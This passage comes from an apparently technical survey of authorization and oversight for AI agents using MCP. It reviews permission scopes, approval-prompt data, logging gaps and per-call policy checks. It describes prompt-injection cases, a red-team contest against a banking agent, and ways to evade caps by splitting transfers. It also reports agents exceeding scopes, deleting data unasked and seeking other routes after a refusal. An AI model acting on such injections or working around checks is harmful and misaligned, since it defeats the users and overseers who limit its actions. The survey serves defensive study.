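Action tools accounted for 27% of downloads in November 2024 and 65% in February 2026, but downloads are a rough measure of use. Stein had download figures for only 3,854 of the 19,388 servers, and these count installations, not tool calls. Each download of a server also counts towards every tool on it, including tools that nobody calls.

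The download figures also leave out remote servers, which users don't need to install. The figures mainly cover servers that run on the user's own machine and normally take their credentials from the environment, so OAuth and EMA don't govern most of the connections behind the 65%.

General-purpose tools, such as those that control a web browser, make permissions harder to interpret. A scope like `mail.send` identifies a class of operations, but a browser tool can send a message, pay a bill or delete a file, depending on the page. An administrator can therefore infer very little about what a call will do from the permission to use such a tool. The share of downloads that went to servers with general-purpose tools rose from 41% to 50% over the same period, and 94% of those downloads involved tools that can act.

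Ordinary servers can also offer a wide range of tools. *Securing the Model Context Protocol (MCP)* (2025) reports that GitHub's official server has over 90, including one that deletes files.

### Credentials on public servers

In *A First Measurement Study on Authentication Security in Real-World Remote MCP Servers*, Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found candidate servers through two search engines for internet-connected machines, then confirmed that 7,973 were live by sending each candidate an opening MCP message. Of the live servers, 40.55% required no authentication, 29.00% used a fixed token or API key, and 30.45% used OAuth. At the roughly 70% without OAuth, nobody makes an OAuth grant-time decision, and EMA can't help until the operator adds OAuth.

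In these percentages, a hobbyist's experiment and a large company's service each count as one server. Zhou and colleagues examined a random sample of the servers without authentication and found that most were tests or demonstrations, but one let anyone query more than 5,000 customer records.

*Exposed by Design* (2026) reports a higher share of servers without OAuth, at 380 of the 414 audited (91.8%). These include servers with fixed tokens, some of which were empty or easy to guess. In a wider pool of 640 servers, it found 687 tools that offered operating-system command execution without requiring a credential.

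Servers that do use OAuth often implement it badly. Zhou and colleagues tested 119 and found at least one flaw in each. But they started from 2,428 OAuth servers, tested only those that let clients register themselves, and had to drop 316 because of strict enterprise access controls. The sample therefore probably leaves out the best-protected servers. The most common flaws involved self-registration, and they help an attacker obtain a token, which is a different problem from misuse of a valid one.

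An external scan can't measure how broad the tokens are. A server may publish the scopes it supports, but the scopes a user granted are normally available only to the client and the authorization server. *We Urgently Need Privilege Management in MCP* (2025) concludes that MCP applications often run with excessive privileges, but its analysis covers their use of programming interfaces and system resources, so it can't show how often a client holds `mail.send` when `mail.read` would be enough.

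### Permissions that people never use

Oso's *Least Privilege Research Report 2026* found that 2.4 million workers used only 4% of their 3.6 billion application permissions over 90 days. Oso, which sells authorization software, published it with Cyera. The report concludes that agents will inherit the unused 96% and turn it into a security crisis.

Much of the unused 96% belongs to people who don't use the application. In most applications, only 4 in 100 workers did anything during the 90 days. Active workers used 17% of their permissions. Multiplying the two figures gives 0.7%, not the overall 4%, so Oso must have averaged them differently. The 17% is more relevant to agents, because someone who connects an assistant to an application presumably uses that application.

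Oso defines a permission as an action on a type of resource, and counts it as fully used if it is used once in 90 days. If the worker in the mailbox example sent one message in that time, her permission to send mail would count as fully used. An administrator who revoked every unused permission would leave `mail.send` in place, and the assistant could still forward the invoices. Revoking unused permissions would help more in a case like PocketOS, whose token had powers that its owner never meant to use.

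The finding implies that a worker's permissions are a poor guide to what her agent needs, and that copying them gives the agent powers nobody planned for, but not that the agent will use those powers. Oso claims that agents run continuously, test what they can do and then do it, but the data describe human workers, except for any agents or services that the applications counted as users. An agent connected through OAuth gets only the scopes on its token, which can be narrower than the worker's own access. Permissions that went unused for 90 days may also still be necessary, for example to prepare the annual accounts or handle an emergency.

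Many agents seem to inherit access intended for humans or other systems. In Cloud Security Alliance's *More Than Two-Thirds of Organizations Cannot Clearly Distinguish AI Agent from Human* (2026), 52% of respondents said that this happens at least sometimes, and 74% said that agents often receive more access than necessary. The Alliance, an industry association, surveyed 228 IT and security professionals in January 2026. Aembit, which sells access management for agents, paid for the survey and helped write the questions.

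### Whether the host asks at all

A person can review a call only if the host pauses for approval before running it. Majeed, Mahmoud and Nadi (2026), in *An Empirical Study of Model Context Protocol Applications*, examined the code of 1,723 hosts on GitHub. They labelled 50 by hand and used a language model to label the rest. The model was 96.5% accurate on a sample they checked.

Only 37.2% of the hosts had a step that blocks a tool call until the user approves it. MCP recommends that a person always be able to deny a call, so most of these hosts did not follow the recommendation. NextChat, for instance, passes the model's request directly to the tool and only logs it. ChatMCP shows a dialog that the user has to answer before the call runs.

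More hosts (77.2%) let users switch servers or tools on and off in advance. One host in five had neither an approval step nor such a switch.

The share of users who see approval prompts may be much higher than 37.2%, because the study counts a little-used project the same as a popular one and includes developers' testing tools. It could also be lower, because a host with an approval step may let the user turn it off. 5ire, one of the hosts that Majeed and colleagues describe, offers "always" as an answer.

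### How to read a 97% approval rate

The largest body of usage data comes from Anthropic, which has a stake in how people read it. Its *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of permission prompts in its coding agent. Anthropic published the figure on 7 August to explain why it was replacing most prompts with an automatic check. It takes the figure as a sign that many users click without reading, but accepts that most prompts are probably for safe, routine commands.

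The approval rate can't show which explanation is right. Let d be the share of prompts for calls that shouldn't run, g the rate at which users approve the good calls, and b the rate at which they approve the bad ones. The overall approval rate is then

a = (1 − d) × g + d × b

Suppose that 1 call in 100 shouldn't run. Users who refuse every bad call (b = 0) approve 97% of all calls if they approve about 98% of the good ones. Users who approve every bad call (b = 1) also approve 97% of all calls if they approve about 97% of the good ones. We therefore can't tell from the overall approval rate alone whether users stop bad calls.

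Anthropic points out that users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents to them, so they are willing to say no. But people may reject a plan because they prefer a different approach, so plan rejections are a poor comparison for requests to run one command. Planting known bad calls is a clearer test of attention. In Anthropic's trial, paid testers stopped only 13.6% of them, which suggests inattention, at least among people who weren't working on their own projects.

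The 97% also excludes calls that triggered no prompt. A quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions start in a mode that skips permission prompts. As of June 2026, 43% of active command-line users had written rules that let the agent run any program in a language such as Python. Anthropic considers such rules practically the same as allowing every command. People therefore review a smaller share of calls than the approval figures might suggest.

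Experience doesn't seem to make people stricter about approval prompts. According to The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*, new Claude Code users approve everything automatically in about 20% of sessions. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) cites usage data in which experienced users do this more often but also interrupt the agent more often. Interrupting works well when an agent is slowly going wrong, but it can't recall a message the agent has already sent.

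Wu and colleagues also surveyed 203 developers in August and September 2026. Of those who carefully reviewed most or all of the code their agents wrote, 61% still often approved at least one type of action without looking closely. Code review can miss the harm from these actions, because a command can delete data or expose a secret without leaving a trace in the code. Developers who knew of security incidents or worrying practices approved actions this way more often than those who didn't. Knowing the danger may not be enough to change the habit, or heavy users may hear about more incidents. The sample isn't representative, and people may misjudge how closely they read.

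Some prompts don't tell even an attentive user enough to judge the action. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analyses 290 reports about agents and users' files, and finds that user review contributed to the problem in 105. In 80 of them the user had approved actions automatically, and in 31 the prompt was uninformative; some reports are in both groups. For example, a prompt to run `python3 setup.py` looks routine but doesn't show what the script will do. Because these are all reports of problems, they can't show how often automatic approval causes none.

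*Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) suggests that repeated approval may reflect habit, fatigue or pressure to deliver rather than growing trust. It also describes how agents tend to look for another way to do the same thing after a refusal. If the user objected to the goal and not to the particular command, one refusal may not be enough to stop the agent.

Software increasingly reviews agents' calls. Since 14 August 2026, new Claude Code sessions on several plans have used auto mode by default, in which a classifier checks each call and blocks those it considers dangerous. On 22 October, Anthropic announced the same default for most Claude apps on those plans. At Gusto, an Anthropic customer, the classifier had blocked at least one call in about 10% of sessions since mid-May. This shows that the classifier does block calls, but not how many of the blocked calls the user would have wanted.

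### What the logs record

If the worker's company discovers the forwarded invoices the next day and wants to know what happened, several systems may have part of the answer.

| Record | What it can show | What it normally lacks |
|---|---|---|
| Identity provider's sign-in log | The worker signed in to the assistant at 9:00 | What the assistant did afterwards |
| EMA's audit trail | The assistant's client got access to the mail server on her behalf | The tool calls |
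| MCP server's log | A `send_mail` call at 11:00, with its arguments, if the operator records them | What she had asked for |
| Mail provider's log | A message left her account for an outside address | Whether she or the assistant wrote it |
| Host's log | Her request, the invoice and the call, if the host keeps them | Whether the provider delivered the message |

The first two records lack the tool calls because these never pass through the identity provider, but EMA's audit trail adds a record of the connection. When employees connect services themselves, they consent at the service's authorization server, and the employer may have no record of it. With EMA, the employer can list the clients that had access to the mail server for this worker, which narrows the search.

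The mail provider may well record the worker as the sender of messages her assistant sent. An access token typically identifies the user whose account it opens and the client that holds it. If the service logs only the user, the assistant's messages look like hers. Logging the client too would distinguish the assistant's messages from her own, but it would not distinguish the message she wanted from the one caused by the injected instruction, because the same client sent both.

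A request gets harder to attribute with each service it passes through. Of the 119 servers that Zhou and colleagues tested, 81 (68%) connected to another service on the user's behalf. The MCP server gets its own token for that service, and the request may not identify the assistant that started it. *AIP* (2026), a proposal for agent identities, criticizes OAuth for authenticating the last step without recording the chain of delegation behind it. An ordinary token does lack this record, but OAuth's token exchange can add one.

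Many organisations make the problem worse by letting agents share identities. In the Aembit-funded survey, 43% used shared service accounts for agents and 31% let agents operate under human identities. If three agents use one account, no one can tell from its log which of them acted. Unsurprisingly, 68% could not clearly distinguish agent activity from human activity, though Aembit had an interest in this finding.

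Hosts could fill in much of what is missing, since they have both the request and the call. Majeed and colleagues found logging in 90.8% of hosts, but they counted any host that logged some part of its interactions with MCP servers, even just the connection. Surapani and colleagues conclude that few documented deployments reliably let people trace an action to a person, keep it within what that person delegated and contest it afterwards.

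### Why nobody can yet give a failure rate

Cloud Security Alliance's *More Than Half of Organizations Experience AI Agent Scope Violations* (2026) reports that agents had exceeded their intended permissions at 53% of organisations. The Alliance collected 445 survey responses in September and November 2025, and Zenity, which sells security for agents, paid for the work.

The 53% is a share of organisations, so an organisation whose agents exceeded their permissions once counts the same as one whose agents did so a thousand times. "Intended permissions" is also ambiguous, since it could cover an agent that misused a scope it had or one that gained access it should never have had. Respondents may not have known about every violation, because only 16% were highly confident that they could detect threats specific to agents. Zenity's chief executive went further than the 53% and called violations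 "routine for 9 in 10 organizations", apparently because only 8% of respondents answered "never".

Anthropic has come closer to counting the actions themselves, using Claude Code sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged. It included only accounts that had agreed to this use of their data. A model graded how much harm each session contained and how explicitly the user had asked for it. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested, such as deleting rows from a production database, occurred in 6.3% of sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of sessions in auto mode.

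Both percentages come from sessions that had already attracted suspicion, so they are not failure rates for ordinary use. The difference between them may partly reflect who chooses auto mode and for which tasks. The grading did not account for scopes, and coding agents often act through the command line without an OAuth token.

None of these studies counts unauthorised actions within granted scopes, and perhaps nobody has published such a count. It would need at least the following data:

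1. A random sample of all tool calls over a period, with their arguments, including calls that nobody complained about.
2. The scopes on the token at the time of each call.
3. What the user had asked for, including any later changes and approvals.
4. What the call actually did at the service.

The host has records of the user's request and the agent's tool calls, the authorization server has the granted scopes, and the service has a record of what each call did. Someone would have to join these records by a common identifier, then read private conversations and mail to decide whether each call served the request.

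The sample would also have to be large. If 1 call in 10,000 were unauthorised, a million calls would contain about 100 such cases, enough to estimate the rate to within about 20%. But reviewers who wrongly flagged 1 legitimate call in 1,000 would add nearly 1,000 false cases, making the problem look about 11 times as common as it is. Asking users about each flagged call would remove many of these errors, if the users still remembered what they had wanted.

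## Experiments with a check placed before execution

Unauthorised calls are easier to count in a laboratory than in the field, because whoever writes a test task knows which calls it requires. In 2026, several teams checked each of an agent's tool calls before execution and counted the harmful calls that still got through. Some teams also measured how much useful work the check prevented.

### How a per-call check decides

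The check has to hold the call until it has made a decision. In the Open Agent Passport, the system that Uchibeke built around his `authorize` function, the framework's hook does this. It sends the call to a policy engine together with the agent's "passport", a signed record of what the agent may do and within what limits. The engine then works through a fixed sequence:

1. If the passport isn't active, deny the call.
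2. If the passport doesn't list the capability that the call needs, deny it.
3. If no policy covers that capability, deny it.
4. If the agent's owner has proved less about their identity than the policy demands, deny it.
5. If the call breaks one of the policy's rules, deny it.
6. If the passport requires a person's approval, escalate the call to that person.
7. Otherwise, allow it.

The published policy for refunds, for instance, denies any call whose amount exceeds the agent's limit, or whose currency or reason code isn't on the agent's list. An agent with a limit of $100 can't charge $500, regardless of the model's reasoning. The engine returns an explanation with each denial, and the agent can pass it on to the user or try something else.

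The check achieves little if the agent can bypass it. If the assistant's own process holds the mail token, a script it writes could contact the mail provider directly. The remedy is to keep the credential away from the agent and attach it to a request only after approval. The current version of the monitor in *Policy Compiler for Secure Agentic Systems* (Palumbo, Choudhary and colleagues, 2026) can do this for web requests. Sharma and colleagues suggest something similar for websites that haven't adopted their system, PAuth. A trusted proxy would hold the OAuth tokens, check each call and turn the approved ones into ordinary OAuth requests. The website would need no changes, but anyone who took over the proxy would have every token in it.

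### Approving one exact call

Suppose the check escalates the message with the invoice total, and the worker approves it later. If the software records only that she approved `send_mail`, the assistant could read another invoice in the meantime and send a different message under the same approval. The record therefore has to cover the tool, the recipient, the body and any attachments. The software can store a hash of the whole call when the worker sees it and compare that with a hash of the call about to run. It should put the arguments into a standard order before hashing, so that harmless differences in layout don't change the result. It should also accept each approval only once, or the assistant could use a single approval to pay the same bill repeatedly.

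When the engine answers immediately, binding its decision to the call takes almost no extra work, because the hook still holds the call that the engine examined. A delay breaks that connection, and the facts behind the decision can change too. While the request waits for the worker's approval, the administrator may withdraw her access, or other payments may use up a spending limit. Her approval shows that she wants the call, but the company may no longer allow it. The engine therefore has to run the policy again after she approves, on the same arguments and with current facts.

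None of the systems below fully tests this. Uchibeke specifies escalation but hasn't built it into his reference software, so companies that need it have to add their own. Sharma and colleagues acknowledge that a bank balance can change after an agent reads it but before the agent pays, and that an agent could replay an authorised call from another session. They leave both problems to the server, which would have to lock the balance and keep sessions apart. Palumbo and colleagues address a smaller timing problem by making their monitor wait to decide until its record of events includes everything the call depends on.

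### The Open Agent Passport contest

Uchibeke's company runs a public contest in which people try to talk an AI banking agent into making unauthorised transfers. By March 2026, it had recorded 1,151 sessions and 4,437 decisions by the policy engine. The contest has five tiers, and the paper compares the easiest with the hardest, which carried a $5,000 prize.

| | Permissive policy | Restrictive policy |
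|---|---|---|
| Attempts | 788 | 879 |
| Decisions by the engine | 586 | 1,911 |
| Calls denied | 5 | 1,911 |
| Successful attacks | 588 (74.6%) | 0 |

In the permissive tier, attackers won slightly more often than the engine allowed a call, because seven of their wins came before the engine was fully connected.

The paper's conclusion attributes the 74.6% to attacks in which the model was the primary defence. But the engine was running in both tiers, so the experiment compares a loose policy with a strict one. In the permissive tier, the model refused to make a transfer in 202 of the 788 attempts, about a quarter, while the engine stopped only 5 of the 586 calls that reached it. A company that installs a per-call check but writes loose rules for it could be hardly any safer.

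It is unclear what the strict policy allowed. Uchibeke describes it in one place as having "zero capabilities" and a $0 limit, and in another as permitting transfers to approved recipients within a spending limit. If the passport listed no capabilities, step 2 of the sequence would deny every transfer, which would guarantee zero breaches whatever the attackers tried.

The published denial counts narrow the possibilities but don't settle the matter. Across all tiers, the engine denied 2,419 calls, 1,453 of them because the passport lacked the capability. The strict tier accounted for 1,911 of the denials. Of the 508 outside it, 23 were for malformed requests, so at most 485 were for a missing capability. That leaves at least 968 such denials in the strict tier, just over half of its total. Even if all 1,453 were in the strict tier, 458 of its denials would have had another reason, and malformed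 requests explain only 150 of those. Under the published sequence, a passport with no capabilities should not have produced the remaining 308. Perhaps the policy changed during the contest, or the software runs its tests in a different order from the paper.

*Runtime Compliance Verification for AI Agents* (2026) explains more openly why no attack succeeded against its monitor: the result holds by construction, provided the monitor extracts the facts correctly, because it blocks every violation it is programmed to recognise. Such a result confirms that the software follows its rules, but not that the rules are right. A bank that refused every transfer would pass the same test. To find out whether the contest's rules were right, Uchibeke would have needed honest customers in the strict tier, and he reports none.

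Participants also chose their own tier, so the two groups may have differed, and most relied on persuasion instead of technical attacks. Uchibeke acknowledges both limits and discloses that he founded the company behind the system.

The contest does support the narrower claim that persuading the model has no effect on the engine's checks. In several sessions, participants convinced the model that a transfer was legitimate and urgent, and the model emitted the call. The engine still blocked it because the amount was over the limit or the recipient wasn't on the list.

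Speed is unlikely to be an obstacle. The engine took a median of 53 milliseconds over 1,000 requests, including about 20 to fetch the passport, 15 to evaluate the rules and 10 to sign the record. This excludes the network trip between the agent and the service. Running the check locally took longer, 174 milliseconds, because it had to start a separate Python process. Uchibeke puts a typical tool call at 200 milliseconds to several seconds, so users would hardly notice either delay.

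### PAuth and the quarter of a balance

A fixed policy can block payments to strangers, but it can't be used to check whether the user asked for a particular payment today. PAuth starts from the wording of the user's request. In Sharma and colleagues' main example, the user asks an agent to pay a quarter of her Citi balance from her Chase account.

The user signs the text of the task, and her software sends it to both banks. A language model at Chase translates the sentence into a short program, and ordinary code reduces the program to the one call that Chase should expect:

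transfer(from: user's Chase account, to: Citi, amount: Citi balance ÷ 4)

Sharma and colleagues call this expected call a slice. The agent then requests the balance from Citi, which returns $400 in a signed "envelope" that records the balance and its source. When the agent asks Chase to transfer $100, it attaches the envelope. Chase verifies Citi's signature, calculates 400 ÷ 4 = 100 and accepts the call. It won't accept $101, or $100 to another recipient, unless the user confirms the change. The agent can't invent a higher balance because it can't forge Citi's signature.

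This gives the server the user's request, which it lacks under plain OAuth. The server could also distinguish Monday's call to the outside bookkeeper from Tuesday's, because only Monday's signed task includes forwarding the invoices. Tuesday's call would match nothing in the signed task, so the mail server would ask the worker about it.

To test the design, the team built AuthBench from AgentDojo, a widely used set of simulated banking, Slack, travel and office tasks, and added some shopping tasks. PAuth accepted all 100 benign tasks and blocked all 634 adversarial calls, which changed a recipient or an amount, used a tool the task didn't need, or skipped a condition. The paper counts a call as blocked if PAuth asks the user about it, so each adversarial call would have prompted a question, and a user who clicked "yes" without reading would have let the call through.

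Only 71 of the 100 accepted tasks ran without a question in AgentDojo's original wording. One of the others asked the agent to add a new colleague to "the necessary channels", with the details given in someone's message. The team rewrote the task to include her name, her email address and the two channels. In real use, the agent is supposed to do this rewriting and highlight what it has filled in, and the user signs the result. This gives attackers another way in, because the agent has to read the message to fill in the details, and an injected instruction could lead it to enter the wrong address. The protection then depends on the user noticing the wrong address before signing.

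Sharma and colleagues explicitly assume that the user reviews every task carefully and that the server's model translates an unambiguous task correctly. Their results support the second assumption for tasks like those in AuthBench. Two of the researchers inspected the slices for all 100 tasks and found no errors, and three other models correctly translated every task they received from a subset. The adversarial calls are weaker evidence because the researchers generated them by altering correct calls, and a system that requires an exact match will reject an altered value almost by definition, as long as the slice is right.

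They expect a wrong translation to lead to a harmless extra question, since a wrong slice would rarely match the call an attacker wants. That argument is good for attacks but weaker for plain mistakes, because two language models that read the same sentence may well misread it in the same way. If the assistant and the mail server both take the colleague's first name to mean her namesake in another department, the call will match the slice.

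The mailbox task also shows when PAuth has to ask the user. Any value that a language model must extract from free text becomes a placeholder that no actual value can match. The invoice amounts are in the message text, so the mail server couldn't recalculate the total and would have to ask the worker even about the message she wanted.

Translation costs between $0.002 and $0.038 per task on average, depending on the model, and each server incurs this cost separately. The loss of privacy may matter more. The software sends the task to every connected server that uses PAuth, including those with no part in it, whereas MCP's architecture is designed to keep the conversation away from servers.

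### The Policy Compiler's 93%

Palumbo and colleagues keep to rules that somebody writes in advance, but they let the rules refer to what happened earlier. Their monitor records every message, tool call and result in a graph, with a link from each event to those it may depend on. One of their rules is a single line in a logical language derived from Datalog:

Deny(a) :- ExternalSend(a), Tainted(a), HasSecret(a)

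It denies an action that sends something outside the organisation if untrusted text may have influenced the action and sensitive data may have flowed into it. The labels for untrusted influence and sensitive data spread along the links, so an email counts as influenced by untrusted text if the agent read an untrusted document at any point before writing it.

In a small test, an agent running GPT-4.1-mini had to summarise a document that contained an injected instruction to send secret merger plans to an outside "auditor". The agent sent the plans in all five trials when it had only a warning in its prompt, and in none when the monitor was used. With the monitor, it still emailed an ordinary report to a colleague every time.

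The rule would block the forwarded invoices, which came from strangers and contain company data, but not the message to the namesake. It would also block the invoices from going to the bookkeeper on Monday, when the worker wanted them sent.

In the best-known result, the monitor raised the pass rate on six difficult tasks from 48% to 93%. The tasks came from τ²-bench, which simulates customer service for an airline and a shop, and each was chosen because it was likely to provoke a particular policy violation. Three models ran each task five times with the monitor and five times without it, passing 84 of 90 trials with it and 43 of 90 without. The abstract presents these pass rates as policy compliance. The paper reports that compliance with the monitor was complete, and that the six remaining failures were ordinary errors such as using the wrong payment method.

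A later version of the paper, retitled *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems*, covers all 164 airline and shop tasks, with four trials per task, model and arrangement. The monitor, now called FORGE, raised average success from 74.7% to 81.5% on the airline tasks and from 86.3% to 87.4% on the shop tasks. These gains of about 7 points and 1 point are a fairer estimate than the earlier 45 points. They are still encouraging, because a check that refuses calls could easily have lowered the success rate. Success didn't fall, because an agent whose call is refused learns the reason and often finds a permitted alternative.

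FORGE's guarantee holds only if every relevant action passes through the monitor, so it doesn't cover code that opens its own network connection. The recorded facts must also be true, which is hard to ensure when they come from a conversation. Under one airline rule, a customer can't cancel because of an accidental booking, and customers in the test tried to describe the accident as a change of plans. The rule is fixed, but something has to decide from the messages what reason the customer gave. The policy must also be complete, because the monitor doesn't check conditions that the policy leaves out.

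In the customer-service tests, the median FORGE decision took less than a millisecond, and whole tasks ran at most 7% longer. In the test with the merger plans, tasks ran 35% to 104% longer, partly because the agent kept trying after each refusal.

### The price in unfinished work

Fixed rules suit customer service because the airline has already written down its policy. They fit AgentDojo less well because its tasks vary widely and often require the agent to act on text from other people. FORGE's provenance rules, which track where content came from, cut successful attacks on AgentDojo from 14.1% to 0.9%, but they also reduced the share of ordinary tasks that agents completed from 83.7% to 62.5%. Under a stricter information-flow policy, agents completed only 33.2%.

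Two other tests support the same conclusion. *AIRGuard* (2026) compares rules in the agent's prompt with a guard that inspects its calls, and finds that the prompt alone helps only a little. *Influence Is Not Authority* (2026) evaluates guards built by other groups, including AgentWatcher, which cancels a call when it judges that outside text has improperly influenced the agent.

| System | Arrangement | Attacks that succeeded | Usefulness score |
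|---|---|---|---|
| FORGE | Prompting only | 14.1% | 83.7% |
| FORGE | With provenance rules | 0.9% | 62.5% |
| AIRGuard | No guard | 22% | 86% |
| AIRGuard | Rules in the prompt | 17% | 86% |
| AIRGuard | Guard on calls | 4% | 75% |
| AgentWatcher | Off | 16% | 60% |
| AgentWatcher | On | 0% | 28% |

The tests differ in their tasks, models and scoring, so the table can't rank the systems. Even tests that share a benchmark may not include the same attacks. Before rerunning a rival checker on AgentDojo's 949 attacked cases, *AgentCap* (2026) had to restore two travel attacks that the rival's published code had switched off.

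Whether the loss is worth accepting depends on how common attacks are. FORGE's rules cost 21.2 completed tasks in every 100 ordinary ones and prevent 13.2 successful attacks in every 100 attacked ones. If p is the share of tasks that somebody attacks, the number of ordinary tasks lost for each attack prevented is

(1 − p) × 21.2 ÷ (p × 13.2)

The check blocks about 14 legitimate tasks for each attack it prevents if one task in 10 is an attack, and about 159 if one in 100 is. A company might give up 159 meeting reminders to keep its customer database private, but not to prevent one misdirected lunch invitation. It could also have the check escalate doubtful calls to a person instead of denying them. That would save many of the lost tasks but produce more prompts, and people approve most prompts anyway.

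These losses all occur because FORGE treats everything a model writes as dependent on every message it has read, since nobody can tell from outside which ones mattered. After one email from a stranger, all later actions count as tainted. Some guards try to measure dependence more finely by scoring how strongly a piece of text influenced a call. But legitimate actions, like the message with the invoice total, also depend on outside text, and *Influence Is Not Authority* found no threshold on such a score that cleanly separated authorised from unauthorised actions. With the threshold set so that no authorised action raised an alarm, the score caught 12 of 48 unauthorised actions with one model and 18 of 48 with another.

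### Fixed rules or a model as judge

A second language model can also serve as the check. *ScopeJudge* (2026) defines this judge as a function that takes a written policy, some or all of the run so far and the proposed call, and returns yes or no before the call executes. Unlike a fixed rule, the judge could read the worker's request and detect that nobody asked for the invoices to be sent anywhere.

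However, the judge reads text that an attacker may have written. An injected instruction could claim that the worker approved the transfer earlier, and the judge might accept that claim. Palumbo and colleagues cite an evaluation in which attackers who adapted their methods got past all 12 published defences they tried, more than 90% of the time. A fixed rule about recipients isn't vulnerable to false claims in the text it checks, though an attacker may be able to manipulate the facts it relies on.

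Direct comparisons are still small. In *ToolGuardian* (2026), logical rules, a simpler program and a language model each classified all 20 scenarios correctly. The team wrote the scenarios and the rules together, and *ToolGuardian* warns that the result shows only that the software matches its specification. The language model needed about 2,700 input tokens per decision.

*Jev-Guard* (2026) compares two guards that check an agent's actions, one using an editable tree of policies and the other using a general-purpose model as judge. Both also had explicit rules about scope. Neither let an attacker achieve a complete goal in 64 attacked tasks, although the test for partial violations covered only 48 of them. Review took 1.33 seconds per ordinary task with the policy tree and 4.80 with the judge, but agents completed only 51 of 64 ordinary tasks with the tree, compared with 57 with the judge.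 The tree refused 25 actions in ordinary tasks, and the judge refused 3. The difference of six completed tasks is small, but it fits the idea that a judge that understands the task needs to refuse fewer actions.

Many violations can be caught without that understanding. *LEANGUARD* (2026) sorts the calls that broke policy in simulated customer service and finds 572 authorization failures. In 338 of these, the agent changed something without the customer's confirmation, and in 268 it acted on something the customer didn't own (some calls did both). A fixed rule can catch the first kind if the software reliably records confirmations, and the second by looking up the owner. It makes sense to let rules handle whatever a database can answer, and to use a model only for questions of meaning, such as whether a message fits the request. The model should only be able to add refusals, so that persuading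 it can't get a call past the rules.

A judge that produces a score also needs a threshold, and Ray (2026), in *What Can Be Enforced?*, works out the best possible trade-off between blocking good calls and missing bad ones. His analysis also implies that scores on prerecorded calls may not predict how a guarded agent behaves, because blocking a call changes what the agent does next. This limitation applies to AuthBench's altered calls, but less to the runs with FORGE, where the agents could respond to refusals and sometimes did so by trying the same email again.

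### Permitted calls that add up

Even the strictest rule about single calls doesn't prevent two kinds of harm. The first is an injected action that stays within the policy. If the company's rules allow payments of up to $500 to approved suppliers, an instruction hidden in an invoice can make the agent pay $490 to a supplier whose account a thief controls. A fixed policy would allow this payment because the token is valid and the amount and recipient are within the rules. PAuth would ask the user about it if her task didn't call for it.

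The other is a series of calls that are individually harmless, such as ten transfers of $490 that each stay under the $500 cap but together move $4,900. Uchibeke calls this "structuring", after the way money launderers split deposits, and acknowledges that the Open Agent Passport can't detect it because its engine evaluates each call independently. His sample passport includes a daily cap of $25,000, but the published rules can't use stored information, so the engine has no running total of its own to compare with that cap.

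Ray proves a more general result, that a fixed gate can enforce exactly those safety rules whose permitted histories it can recognise from the information it stores. For example, a gate that stores nothing between calls can limit the amount of each payment but not the total paid in a day.

One stored number is enough to fix the example. Let S be the total already paid today, and a the amount of the next transfer. With a daily limit of $1,000, the rule becomes

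allow only if a ≤ 500 and S + a ≤ 1,000

The first two transfers bring S to $980. A third would bring it to $1,470, so the gate blocks it. The gate must add the amount to S when it allows the call, before the payment finishes. Otherwise, if two transfers arrived together when S was $490, the gate would calculate a total of $980 for each and allow both.

A running total can't detect other combinations, such as reading a confidential file and then writing to an outsider, for which the gate needs a history like FORGE's. The next version of the Open Agent Passport, still a draft, keeps a separate total for each agent. If a user had five agents, each with a $1,000 limit, an attacker who reached all five could make two $490 transfers with each and again take $4,900. The bank could keep a total for the whole account, but it doesn't control what the same agents spend elsewhere. Surapani and colleagues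 list aggregate limits and enforcement at the time of the call as the principal gaps in existing systems.
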